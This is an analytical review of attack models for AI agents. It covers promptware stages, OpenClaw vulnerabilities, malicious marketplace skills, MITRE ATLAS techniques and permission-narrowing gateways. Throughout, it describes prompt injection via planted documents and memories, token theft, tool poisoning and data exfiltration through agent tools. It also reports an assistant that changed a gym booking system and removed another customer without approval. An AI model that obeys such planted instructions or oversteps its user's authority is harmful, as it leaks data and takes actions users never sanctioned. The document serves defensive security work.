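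Agents seem to give up this information easily. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 55.1% of 205 attacks on the OpenClaw variant QClaw succeeded. The success rate was 100% for reconnaissance, 85.7% for attempts to get credentials, and 35.7% for attempts to avoid detection.

However, only one of the 36 incidents that Nassi and colleagues reviewed included this kind of reconnaissance. They explain that attackers usually write their text for a particular application and plan the later steps in advance. Those attackers do their research before gaining access, as in the older model. For example, Aim Labs could study Copilot as a customer, and Cline's attacker could read the project's public workflow files. The promptware chain omits this research because it begins when the text enters the model's context.

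Attackers can therefore do reconnaissance before or after they gain access, depending on how much they can learn from outside. The Drift attackers did their reconnaissance after logging in to Salesforce, without using a model.

### Counting stages in 36 incidents

Nassi and colleagues tested their model on 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, recording what happened at each of the seven stages. No attack went through more than five stages.

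| Period | Incidents | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

This makes 22 incidents with four or more stages, and a count of the coded rows gives the same total. The paper's abstract gives 21. Its introduction gives 15, but that figure covers only 2025 and 2026. The 21 may be an error, since one passage counts two five-stage attacks in 2024 and the table lists three.

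Nassi and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. The evidence for this is thin. They don't explain how they searched for incidents or what they left out, and only three of their cases are from 2023. The share of incidents with at least four stages rose from 58% (7 of 12) in 2024 to 71% (15 of 21) in the last period, but the rise would disappear if they had counted one stage fewer in three of those 15.

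Most of the cases are also demonstrations by researchers. One exception is the Freysa heist of November 2024, in which someone persuaded an AI agent, on the 482nd attempt, to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. A single researcher, Johann Rehberger, produced 12 of the 36 cases, and Nassi and his co-authors produced three of the nine with five stages. The sample is good evidence that long attacks work on commercial products. But a company can't infer from it how many stages a real attacker is likely to use, because a researcher demonstrating a worm will add stages that a thief doesn't need.

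### Poisoned memory and tools

Persistence appears in 17 of the 36 incidents, but its strength varies widely. In nine of them, including EchoLeak, the planted text merely stayed in a mailbox, shared document or similar store until a search returned it. Searches tend to favour recent material, so such text becomes less likely to resurface as newer messages arrive.

In six others, the attacker changed something that the agent loads every time, such as its saved memories. In the ChatGPT demonstration of October 2024, for example, the planted memory contained a counter. ChatGPT was to increase the counter at the start of each conversation, open the GitHub page with that number, and follow the instructions there. The attacker could write new instructions at any time, and the user only had to start a conversation for ChatGPT to fetch them.

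That demonstration is one of only two in the review that used the model itself for command and control. The other is Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot that began with a link and then had Copilot repeatedly fetch new instructions for the rest of the session. Attackers who can get an agent to run code usually install ordinary remote-control software instead. They then no longer need the model or its memory, and cleaning up the agent would not remove them.

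A poisoned tool can also keep affecting an agent. The review includes a malicious server, built for the Model Context Protocol plugin standard, that stole users' conversations. Nassi and colleagues do not classify it as persistent, although such a server would normally stay connected until someone removed it.

### OpenClaw's six stages

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can run commands and control a browser. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed Moltbot, then OpenClaw, by the end of January 2026. Users extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code that they mostly download from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

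Security researchers filed 470 advisories (reports of specific flaws) against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts them by the part of the software affected and proposes a six-stage attack chain: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five of the stages come from ATT&CK. The paper adds context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model takes to be true or wanted, so that it calls tools on the attacker's behalf. It treats this stage as the defining feature of attacks on agents, because the software that enforces the rules receives only an ordinary tool call.

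Three of the flaws show how the later stages work. OpenClaw's central gateway checks credentials and passes messages between the other components. When the model called a tool, it could specify the gateway's address, and OpenClaw would connect to that address and send its access token. An attacker who manipulated the model could therefore have the token sent to their own server. With the token, they could log in to the real gateway and edit the list of commands that OpenClaw runs without asking. The next command on that list would run with full access to the user's computer.

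OpenClaw's developers have fixed all three flaws. They fixed the first by making the tool reject any gateway address that the user had not configured. This check works even if an attacker has completely manipulated the model, which weakens the claim that ordinary rules cannot deal with context manipulation. A rule that checks only whether the agent may use a tool will miss the attack, but one that also checks where the data is going may stop it.

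Only 11 of the 470 advisories (2.3%) concern the model's context, compared with 121 for the gateway and 119 for the connections to messaging apps. Context manipulation may still be common, because advisories cover particular bugs rather than the model's general tendency to follow planted text. But the counts do show how much conventional software surrounds an agent, and how much of it can fail without anyone tricking the model. In 13 cases, OpenClaw checked whether users were authorized by using names they could change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, anyone who renamed themselves "alice" could give orders to an agent that was supposed to obey only Alice.

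### How many malicious add-ons?

The Hacker News article that declared the kill chain obsolete said that roughly 12% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, were malicious. The figure comes from an audit by the security company Koi. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, or 11.9%, were malicious, and that 335 of the 341 seemed to come from one campaign.

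Koi updated its count on 16 February to 824 malicious skills out of more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to under 8%, so the 12% figure was out of date when the article appeared in March.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a count by the Chinese security company Antiy, which had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to a single account. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's even though it is eleven days older. The count may depend heavily on the scanner. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes an analysis of 67,453 submitted skills with three scanning tools. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and 0.69% by all three. None of these counts measures how many people installed a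 malicious skill, and twelve accounts publishing near-copies can raise the percentage of skills that are malicious without reaching many victims.

Most of the skills Koi found tried to trick the user into installing malware, rather than misusing the agent's permissions directly. In the skills' instructions, the attackers claimed that another program was needed and told the user to download it or paste a command into a terminal. On a Mac, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one such skill, which was presented as a source of financial data but had no working features. OpenClaw loaded the skill's text with the same authority as instructions from the agent's owner, and passed the download request on to the user. The attacker relied on the user's trust in the agent, and the malware ran outside OpenClaw's controls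 because the user had started it. In two other skills, Koi found a backdoor hidden among working code, which opened when the agent used the skill as intended.

Publishing on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The campaign's operators also inflated their skills' download counts to rank higher. Ranking could matter more when an agent chooses a skill than when a person does. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), a user can tell OpenClaw to install a skill, and if it is unclear which one they mean, the agent searches ClawHub and takes the top result. By July the marketplace had over 56,000 skills.

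### How many exposed installations?

OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but many users put its control page on the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 such installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys scanned the internet for pages titled with either of the software's two older names, so it may have missed some that already used the new one. Most of the pages it found required a token, so a stranger could see them but not give the agent orders.

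Nine days later the security company SecurityScorecard published a much higher figure, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives as 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses. Headlines could use either number, and both were changing quickly. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a set of third-party notes, mentions a public dashboard that updated every 15 minutes.

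Reports also differ on how many exposed OpenClaw deployments were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine says 63%, while SecurityScorecard's own summary, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The lower figure probably covers only flaws that let an attacker run code. SiliconANGLE puts the number of deployments with such flaws at 12,812, about 32% of 40,214.

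On 1 February, depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) described a flaw that attackers could exploit if a user clicked a malicious link. According to GitLab's advisory, the click could send OpenClaw's token to the attacker, who could then change the agent's settings and run commands. The attack worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, because the victim's own browser made the connection.

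SecurityScorecard concludes that the immediate danger was exposed infrastructure, not the agents' autonomy. In an experiment consistent with this, a researcher from the security company Tenable posted messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asking bots to run a command or reveal details of their computers. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* (2026) reports minimal success, though the researcher expected a determined attacker to do better.

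### A chain based on how agents decide

The workshop paper *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, April 2026) bases its model on the OODA loop, a military description of decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker first plants text in what the agent observes, then corrupts its reasoning so that it adopts a goal or plan that serves the attacker. The agent then acts on other agents and spreads the attack. Finally, these agents together cause harm that is hard to undo, such as an irreversible payment.

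The model is useful for attacks that take effect after a long delay. Piccardo and colleagues describe agents that store records of past successes and reuse them. An attacker who adds a false success to those records may get the agent to repeat a harmful action weeks later as part of its normal routine, with no malicious text in the current task.

Their main example is "The Poisoned Concierge". A personal assistant reads an email that confirms a conference trip and contains hidden instructions. The assistant adopts the goal of opening a "verification wallet", sends its request in harmless-looking pieces through a logistics agent, and triggers a cryptocurrency payment. Piccardo and colleagues say that this example validates their framework, but they invented the scenario, so it can only illustrate the framework. The framework's third phase also assumes several agents that trust one another.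 EchoLeak involved a single assistant, so it would skip that phase.

The incidents don't support their argument that filtering at the edge of a network is becoming obsolete because the real boundary is now the model's context. Okta kept the Drift attackers out with a list of approved internet addresses, and Aim Labs found it harder to get data out of Microsoft's network than to get instructions into Copilot.

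### Is jailbreaking privilege escalation?

Schneier and colleagues compare jailbreaking to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's. The comparison works when the attacker wants something the model would refuse. But an agent's job includes reading private files, sending email and running code. An attacker who plants an instruction to forward a document may not need a jailbreak, because forwarding a document is a normal action for the agent, even when it is done on behalf of the wrong person.

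The essay also appeared on the blog Schneier on Security (2026), where Clive Robinson made this point in the first comment. He described an attack that begins with prompt injection, gets a list of the agent's tools and simply uses them. The first version of the paper allows for this, stating that initial access is enough if the model would perform the requested actions anyway. But it also calls a successful jailbreak "the key" to persistence and lateral movement.

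The problem is hard to see because of how the incidents are coded. Nassi and colleagues record privilege escalation in 33 of the 36 incidents, but many of their labels for it do not describe a jailbreak. EchoLeak's label, for example, is "Auto RAG mix", meaning that Copilot automatically mixed outside email with internal data. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection techniques, re-sorts the labels and finds that some describe how the text arrived and others describe the attacker's goal. These labels account for 16 of the 33 entries. Not counting those 16 as privilege escalation reduces the number of incidents with four or more stages from 22 to 15, and leaving out the stage entirely reduces it to nine.

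Some of the 16 may deserve to stay. One is an attack on the coding tool Cursor that bypassed its approval step, giving the attacker a power the agent did not have before. The OpenClaw attack that rewrote the list of approved commands is an even clearer case. Both attacks changed the agent's permissions, whereas a jailbreak changes only what the model will do with the permissions it has.

The difference affects which defences a company relies on. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against a planted request that would be harmless coming from the user. Some of the defences that Nassi and colleagues list under privilege escalation do help against it, such as marking which text is data or training the model to rank its instructions. They stop the model from obeying the wrong person, so they are defences against prompt injection and would fit better under the first stage.

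### Does "initial access" bring back the missing stage?

Reco's article argued that an attacker who controls an agent can skip initial access, because the agent already has it. Nassi and colleagues make initial access the first stage of their promptware chain. Both can be right because they define the term differently. Reco means a foothold in the victim's systems, such as a working account, while Nassi and colleagues mean that the attacker's text has reached the model. The EchoLeak attacker only needed to get text to the model, since Copilot already had permission to read the files.

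So the new model renames steps that the 2011 model called delivery and exploitation, and does not restore the old break-in. But it does cover a step that Reco's account leaves out, the text's arrival in front of the agent. The defender can control this step by deciding which outsiders may put text there. Cline, for example, could have closed its bot to strangers without changing the bot's permissions.

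Initial access can also involve more than one step. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack on an email assistant more finely. The assistant must retrieve the message, the text must get past the defences, and the model must call the right tool with the right details. The first two steps would both count as initial access under the promptware model. The steps differ considerably in difficulty, and a detector that combined evidence from the more reliable ones with checks on the user's intent did better than existing detectors.

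The promptware chain also covers only attacks that work through a model's input, so it excludes the Drift theft, in which the attackers never sent the model anything. The Cline attack fits the chain up to the point where the bot installed the attacker's package. Nassi and colleagues note that running code may begin a separate, conventional kill chain, as happened when the Cline attacker moved through the build cache to the publishing tokens.

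They account for cases that do not fit by allowing an attacker to skip or merge stages. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order. This is reasonable for a shared vocabulary, but it loses the main advantage of the 2011 chain, in which blocking any one stage stops the intruder. In the promptware model, blocking persistence reliably prevents only command and control, which depends on it. Only initial access and actions on objective occur in all 36 incidents, and three of the attacks needed no other stages.

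## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of techniques instead of a sequence

The promptware model puts an attack's stages in order but lets the attacker skip some of them. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue of techniques with no required order. Defenders pick out the techniques that could be used against a particular system, and they can use the catalogue to describe an attack whether it needs two techniques or ten.

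### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS borrows its structure of tactics and techniques from ATT&CK. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, it had 16 tactics, 14 of them from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). Many of the early entries dealt with attacks on the models themselves, such as poisoning their training data.

The catalogue has since grown much larger because of agents. In November 2025 it had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations (recommended defences) and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. A month earlier there had been 66 techniques. Technique numbers reached 115 in the July 2026 release, but some numbers are unused, so that isn't the total.

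MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, has 16 tactics, of which 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a similar model to practise on. MITRE added the newest tactic, lateral movement, in October 2025. In the tactic's description, MITRE calls agents a valuable target because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

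Each technique has a description, a list of the kinds of system it applies to and, where one exists, a link to the matching ATT&CK entry. MITRE also gives each one a maturity rating. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means somebody has shown it on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it.

The links from ATLAS to ATT&CK need upkeep. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth kept the old identifier, according to the security vendor SCYTHE. The July ATLAS file still had a Defense Evasion tactic linked to that identifier. A company that codes its incidents in both catalogues would have to reconcile the two itself.

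### How an entry gets in

An ATLAS entry usually starts with outside research. In November 2025 Microsoft described SesameOp, a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so its traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, contributed a case study of SesameOp to ATLAS. ATLAS added a new technique based on the case, AI Service API, in its first release of 2026.

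MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs joint research with companies, has organised much of the recent work on ATLAS through a project called Secure AI. The project began in 2024, and the phase that ended in April 2026 had 16 participants, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also set up new ways for outsiders to propose entries, added a filter for maturity ratings and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

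The project has also begun work on threat emulation, in which defenders carry out known attacks on their own systems. The first scenarios used prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote them as Ansible playbooks, scripts that automate a series of tasks, so that a tester can swap in a different model. The team plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating such exercises. Cunningham and Dotter give no results, such as how often the injections worked. A chatbot scenario is a limited test for agents with delegated permissions, because the worst outcome depends on the tools connected to the model.

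### The agent techniques

Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques, which appeared in autumn 2025 and came from a catalogue Zenity had already built. MITRE also renamed an older technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

In context poisoning, an attacker changes what the agent's model reads as it works. They may get the agent to save an instruction in its memory, or put one in a chat thread that continues for weeks. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can affect how the agent later behaves towards everyone else. The attack leaves behind the stored memory or message. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data from May 2026, lists one mitigation, memory hardening, which includes recording where each memory came from and keeping earlier versions so that an administrator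 can undo a bad change.

An attacker who modifies an agent's configuration can affect every agent that shares the file. For example, they might switch off the setting that makes the agent ask a person before it acts. The changed file should be easier to notice than a planted email, because configuration files change less often than inboxes. Segmentation, a defence in ATLAS, would help because it includes rebuilding the agent's container from a clean image before each run. That removes changes made on the machine, but not a malicious file that somebody has already accepted into the project from which the agent loads its settings.

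Attackers can also find credentials in configuration files. MITRE notes that companies often store keys and tokens there for convenience instead of in an encrypted vault. Reading the file may leave no trace unless the company logs file access, but using a stolen key leaves a record in the logs of the service it opens. In two related techniques, the attacker gets the agent to look for credentials, either in the documents it can search or through its tools. The Drift attackers searched for credentials in the support cases they had copied, without using the victim's agent.

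ATLAS lists a technique called "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", in which the attacker gets the agent to put stolen information into the details of an ordinary tool call, such as the body of an email or a field in a customer record. A log of tool calls would show the data and where it went, and an email tool may leave a copy in the sent folder. The most relevant mitigation is to block automatic tool calls, or ask the user to confirm them, once untrusted text has entered the model's context. In another ATLAS entry, the attacker gets around this by planting instructions for the model to wait until the user's next request, because some systems apply the restriction only during the exchange in which the untrusted text appears.

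Techniques added in 2026 cover using a victim's agent for command and control, taking over a machine through an agent that runs on it, and poisoning an agent's tools. In July MITRE divided tool poisoning into three kinds. A malicious tool can mislead the model through its description or the results it returns, or it can do something extra, such as adding the attacker as a blind-copy recipient to every email. The third kind works even if the model is immune to prompt injection, because the model only has to use the tool normally. PromptRiskDB listed no mitigation for tool poisoning in May, although MITRE already rated it as realized.

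The July text also says that a package that only delivers ordinary malware may not count as tool poisoning. By that definition, most of the malicious skills Koi found on ClawHub would belong in another category, since they tried to get the user to install a password stealer. The distinction is useful because a company can deal with the password stealer by controlling what people install, but it can only catch the blind-copy trick by checking what the tool does.

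ATLAS technique entries have no section on detection, whereas MITRE counts 703 detection strategies in the October 2026 version of ATT&CK for company networks and cloud services. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that connects attack techniques to the files, logs and other objects they affect. The D3FEND page for the ATLAS technique *AI Agent Context Poisoning* repeats the ATLAS description but defines no such objects. The descriptions above of what each attack leaves behind are therefore inferences from how the attack works.

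### A planted document, coded in both catalogues

An invented example shows where the two catalogues fit. A furniture company has an AI sales assistant that can read enquiries, search the customer database and send email. An attacker poses as a buyer and uploads a document through the company's online enquiry form. The document lists furniture requirements and, among them, a request to email contact details for all customers in the buyer's industry to an outside address, as references. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's enquiries, it reads the document, looks up the customers and sends the email.

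Intrinsec's *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) also maps attacks to both catalogues, using ATLAS for techniques specific to AI. The table codes the invented attack the same way.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns from the website that an assistant handles enquiries | Search Open Websites/Domains | Search Open Websites/Domains |
| The attacker uploads the document | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Poor fit: Exploit Public-Facing Application assumes a software flaw, but the form works as intended |
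| The assistant follows the planted request | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | No good match before October 2026, when MITRE added prompt injection |
| The assistant looks up the customers | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Partial fit: Data from Information Repositories assumes that the attacker does the searching |
| The database and mail server allow the assistant's actions | No entry: AI Agent Tool Invocation covers the calls, but not the permission behind them | Poor fit: Valid Accounts assumes that the attacker has an account |
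| The assistant emails the records | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Partial fit: Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol means alternative to a command channel, and this attack has none |

ATLAS has a good entry for every step except the fifth. At that step, the attacker does nothing and the systems correctly apply the permissions they were given. The theft becomes possible there because the company let an assistant that reads strangers' documents also search the whole customer database and email anyone. Both catalogues describe what attackers do, so a company that works only from the list of techniques could miss its own mistake.

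The second step has the opposite problem, because several entries fit it. If the company's search system indexes the document, the step could count as RAG Poisoning, planting text in the material that such a system retrieves. If the assistant opens the document through a file tool, the step could instead count as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. MITRE acknowledges the overlap and explains in the July release how some of these entries differ. Two careful analysts could still classify the same upload differently, so anyone counting techniques across incidents needs to know how the analysts chose between overlapping entries.

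### What ATT&CK added in 2026

ATT&CK has started to cover some of the same material. Its April 2026 release added a note on prompt injections written in invisible characters and hidden in emails or documents, according to a version comparison by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The main changes that MITRE announced for that release did not concern agents.

The October release went further by adding what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", presumably attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. It also added a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government infrastructure. Between April and October, the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques. This matches Rees's count of nine additions, which includes prompt injection.

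For agents, prompt injection matters most, because the older ATT&CK entries described that step worst. A security team that already codes its alerts in ATT&CK can now record prompt injection without a second catalogue. The team would still need ATLAS to distinguish poisoned memory from a changed configuration, or to record that data left through the agent's own tools.

### What a catalogue can and can't tell a defender

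ATLAS doesn't require techniques to occur in a fixed order, so it can describe attacks that the promptware chain leaves out. Its entry on using stolen application access tokens covers the Drift theft and links to the matching ATT&CK entry. Another entry covers getting data out through an image, as EchoLeak did.

A defender who wants to know where to block an attack still has to put the techniques in order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (February 2026) did this for OpenClaw. It mapped attack patterns to ATLAS, drew the flow of the attacks and identified the techniques that were chokepoints attackers relied on. In the furniture company's case, the attacker depends on the assistant being able to email an unknown address. Removing that ability would stop this attack even if the model obeyed the document. The list of techniques alone doesn't show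 this, because it doesn't show which steps the attacker could replace.

The list also doesn't show how likely an attack is. A maturity rating records whether somebody has used a technique, so a single confirmed incident can make even a rare technique "realized". The ratings can lag behind events. Cline's attacker apparently planted instructions in a public bug report in January 2026, but in the July file MITRE still rates planting prompts through a public-facing application as only "demonstrated". MITRE may have wanted firmer evidence, since part of the account of the Cline attack is a reconstruction.

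Intrinsec found more public reports of misuse of agents' tools and of supply-chain attacks than of any other threat, and considers these two the most important current risks to companies' language-model systems. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, but the number of reports is only a rough guide to how often attackers succeed, because the reports include research cases as well as real incidents.

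A defender also can't tell from a technique's name whether a particular action was wrong. If an employee had asked the sales assistant to send a customer some references, the log might show the same database search and the same kind of email. The difference is whose request the assistant was carrying out, so the defender needs evidence of that before treating the email as theft.

These limits matter when companies use ATLAS to score themselves. Zenity suggests assessing an organisation's maturity partly by the percentage of relevant techniques that its monitoring covers. There is good reason to be careful with that figure, because a MITRE study of 144 Windows detection rules, included in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, found that mapping rules to ATT&CK does not show how deep or how good the coverage is. A rule that catches one clumsy version of a technique can count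 the same as a rule that catches most versions. The company could have a rule for every step in the sales assistant's ATLAS column, and the assistant could still send the email if those rules looked only for known wording or known bad addresses.

Zenity also has an interest in how people use the catalogue. It contributed to the first 14 agent entries and to five more in early 2026, and it tells customers that matching a product's detections to ATLAS is becoming a sign of quality in a vendor. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and MITRE adapted them before publishing, but a company that monitors agents is more likely to notice and propose attacks that its product can detect. In the July file, MITRE rates three of those 19 entries as realized, one as feasible and 15 as demonstrated, which means researchers have shown that the attack works but there is no confirmed use by real attackers.

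*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, places ATLAS in the "Assess" category, for things worth exploring, and says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. The furniture company's developers could go through the agent entries and ask whether each could happen to their assistant. They would probably find the planted document and the outgoing email that way. They would then have to decide whether the assistant needs to email strangers at all.

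## Limiting what an agent may do

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Under this principle, the furniture company's assistant should be able to email strangers only if its task requires it. Saltzer and Schroeder included least privilege in a 1975 list of principles for secure systems, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) still treats that list as the standard reference. The principle suits agents because it limits what they can do even after an attacker has fooled the model.

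### Why the right permissions are hard to choose

An administrator can fit permissions closely to a conventional program because its developers decided in advance what it does. For example, a payroll program that reads staff hours and writes one payment file needs two permissions. An agent gets a goal and chooses its steps as it works, partly based on what it reads. If an employee asks it to sort out a late delivery, it may need only the order record, or also the customer's emails, the courier's website and the refund system. If the administrator allows access only to the order record, the agent will fail at some of its tasks, so the administrator may be tempted to allow all four.

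In a February 2026 draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), the US standards agency NIST asked industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

An agent's steps can surprise people even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, discusses a news report about an AI assistant used to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not undo the second.

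An administrator also has to decide more than which data an agent may access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into the data it may open, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers the data.

The timing of permission checks also matters. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical support agent that checks its permissions only once, at startup. An attacker who later compromises its scheduling add-on can use the stored approvals to reach customers' accounts. Checking every request would help, but Tallam points out that most authorisation software judges each request separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination of permitted actions.

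### Counting the routes out

Each private store an agent can open and each outward channel it can use combine to form a route for data to leak. Suppose an agent reads outside content, can open four private stores (contracts, staff files, customer records and chat history) and has three outward channels (email, web requests and calendar invitations). An instruction planted in that content could tell the agent to take data from any store and send it through any channel, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes.

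| Change | Stores | Channels | Routes for a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Remove one store | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Remove one channel | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Remove one of each | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove all channels | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove all outside content | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Removing a store closes three routes, one for each channel, while removing a channel closes four. But the contents of the stores matter more than the number of routes closed, so a company might gain more by removing the staff files than by removing calendar invitations.

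Removing outside content closes all 12 routes because strangers can no longer add instructions to what the agent reads. This is harder than it sounds because customer records often include text that customers typed into a web form. An agent with no email or web access may therefore still read strangers' words every day.

The count can also be too low. One overlooked channel, like the Teams service in EchoLeak, would raise the total here from 12 to 16. A store that contains passwords may give an attacker access to systems outside the count, as the Drift customers found. The count also covers only data theft, so it leaves out deleted files and fraudulent payments.

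A company could split the agent in two. If each new agent has access to two of the stores, and one has a single channel while the other has two, the number of routes falls from 12 to (2 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 6. But if the two agents can pass files to each other, all 12 routes are possible again.

These changes do much less against an attacker who doesn't rely on planted text. A thief with the agent's access token, as in the Drift case, can read the stores directly and needs neither outside content nor an outward channel. Someone who has taken over an employee's account can ask the agent for the data and read its answer. To limit what either attacker can read, the company has to remove the agent's access to some stores or restrict what it can read in each one.

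### Permissions that narrow at each hop

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents, and each may need less authority than the one before it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system that enforces this narrowing and forbids dangerous combinations, so the company doesn't have to remove a store or channel altogether.

The design assumes a strong attacker who can plant text in anything the agents read, take complete control of one party in the chain (an agent or a tool server, for example), test which actions succeed, and keep their influence for a whole session. It also assumes the attacker cannot work across sessions, compromise the gateway (a separate program that every tool call must pass through), or forge the gateway's signatures. The gateway takes permissions only from a signed record created when the session starts. It treats everything the models read or write as data,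 so none of it can grant a permission.

Each party has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle and X the pairs of actions that it may not combine. When one party delegates to another, the gateway computes the new scope from the first party's scope and the second party's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

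When one party delegates to another, the recipient keeps only the permissions that both parties' scopes contain, but inherits every prohibition from either. Suppose a manager may read contracts, invoices and salaries, and may send email. A coordinating agent's role lets it read contracts and invoices and send email, but forbids it from combining reading confidential documents with sending outside email. It passes a job to a second agent, whose role covers reading invoices and salaries. The second agent can read only invoices, because the coordinating agent did not have the manager's access to salaries and so could not pass it on.

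The session also has a budget with six limits, including the number of hops, irreversible actions and computing cost. What earlier agents have used counts against a new agent's budget, so delegating a task doesn't reset it. Muruaga proves that under these rules no party can reach more than the party that delegated to it, though it may be able to reach just as much. If a company gives every agent the same broad role, delegation doesn't reduce what they can reach.

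A second proof covers the forbidden pairs. Suppose that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires some pair of actions, and that the list X contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no series of permitted actions can produce those outcomes, because the gateway records the first action of the pair and refuses the second. The proof also requires that the list stay fixed during the session and that the gateway check actions one at a time. Some thefts use three steps, such as reading a file, copying it into a new document and sharing that document, so the gateway can also forbid longer sequences.

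The gateway makes further checks before each action. For example, it blocks any action that it cannot log or that doesn't fit the purpose declared at the start of the session.

### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the gateway on three public collections of attacks on agents.

| Collection | Type of attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, 544 cases | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
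| InjecAgent, 510 cases | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 cases | Disruption | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, 200 cases | Stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75% to 100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The figures without the gateway are so high because Muruaga assumed in the tests that the model had already failed. The tests on the first two collections only checked whether the gateway would block the attacker's tool call. In AgentDojo, which simulates tasks such as banking and office work, the test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The results therefore measure how much the gateway stops once a model obeys an attacker, not how often models obey. This is the right measure for a second line of defence.

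The 0% success rates are partly due to Muruaga knowing which outcomes to prevent when writing the list of forbidden combinations for each setting. When one pair was missing from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. A company writing a list for its own systems could easily leave out a pair, and might not find out until somebody used it.

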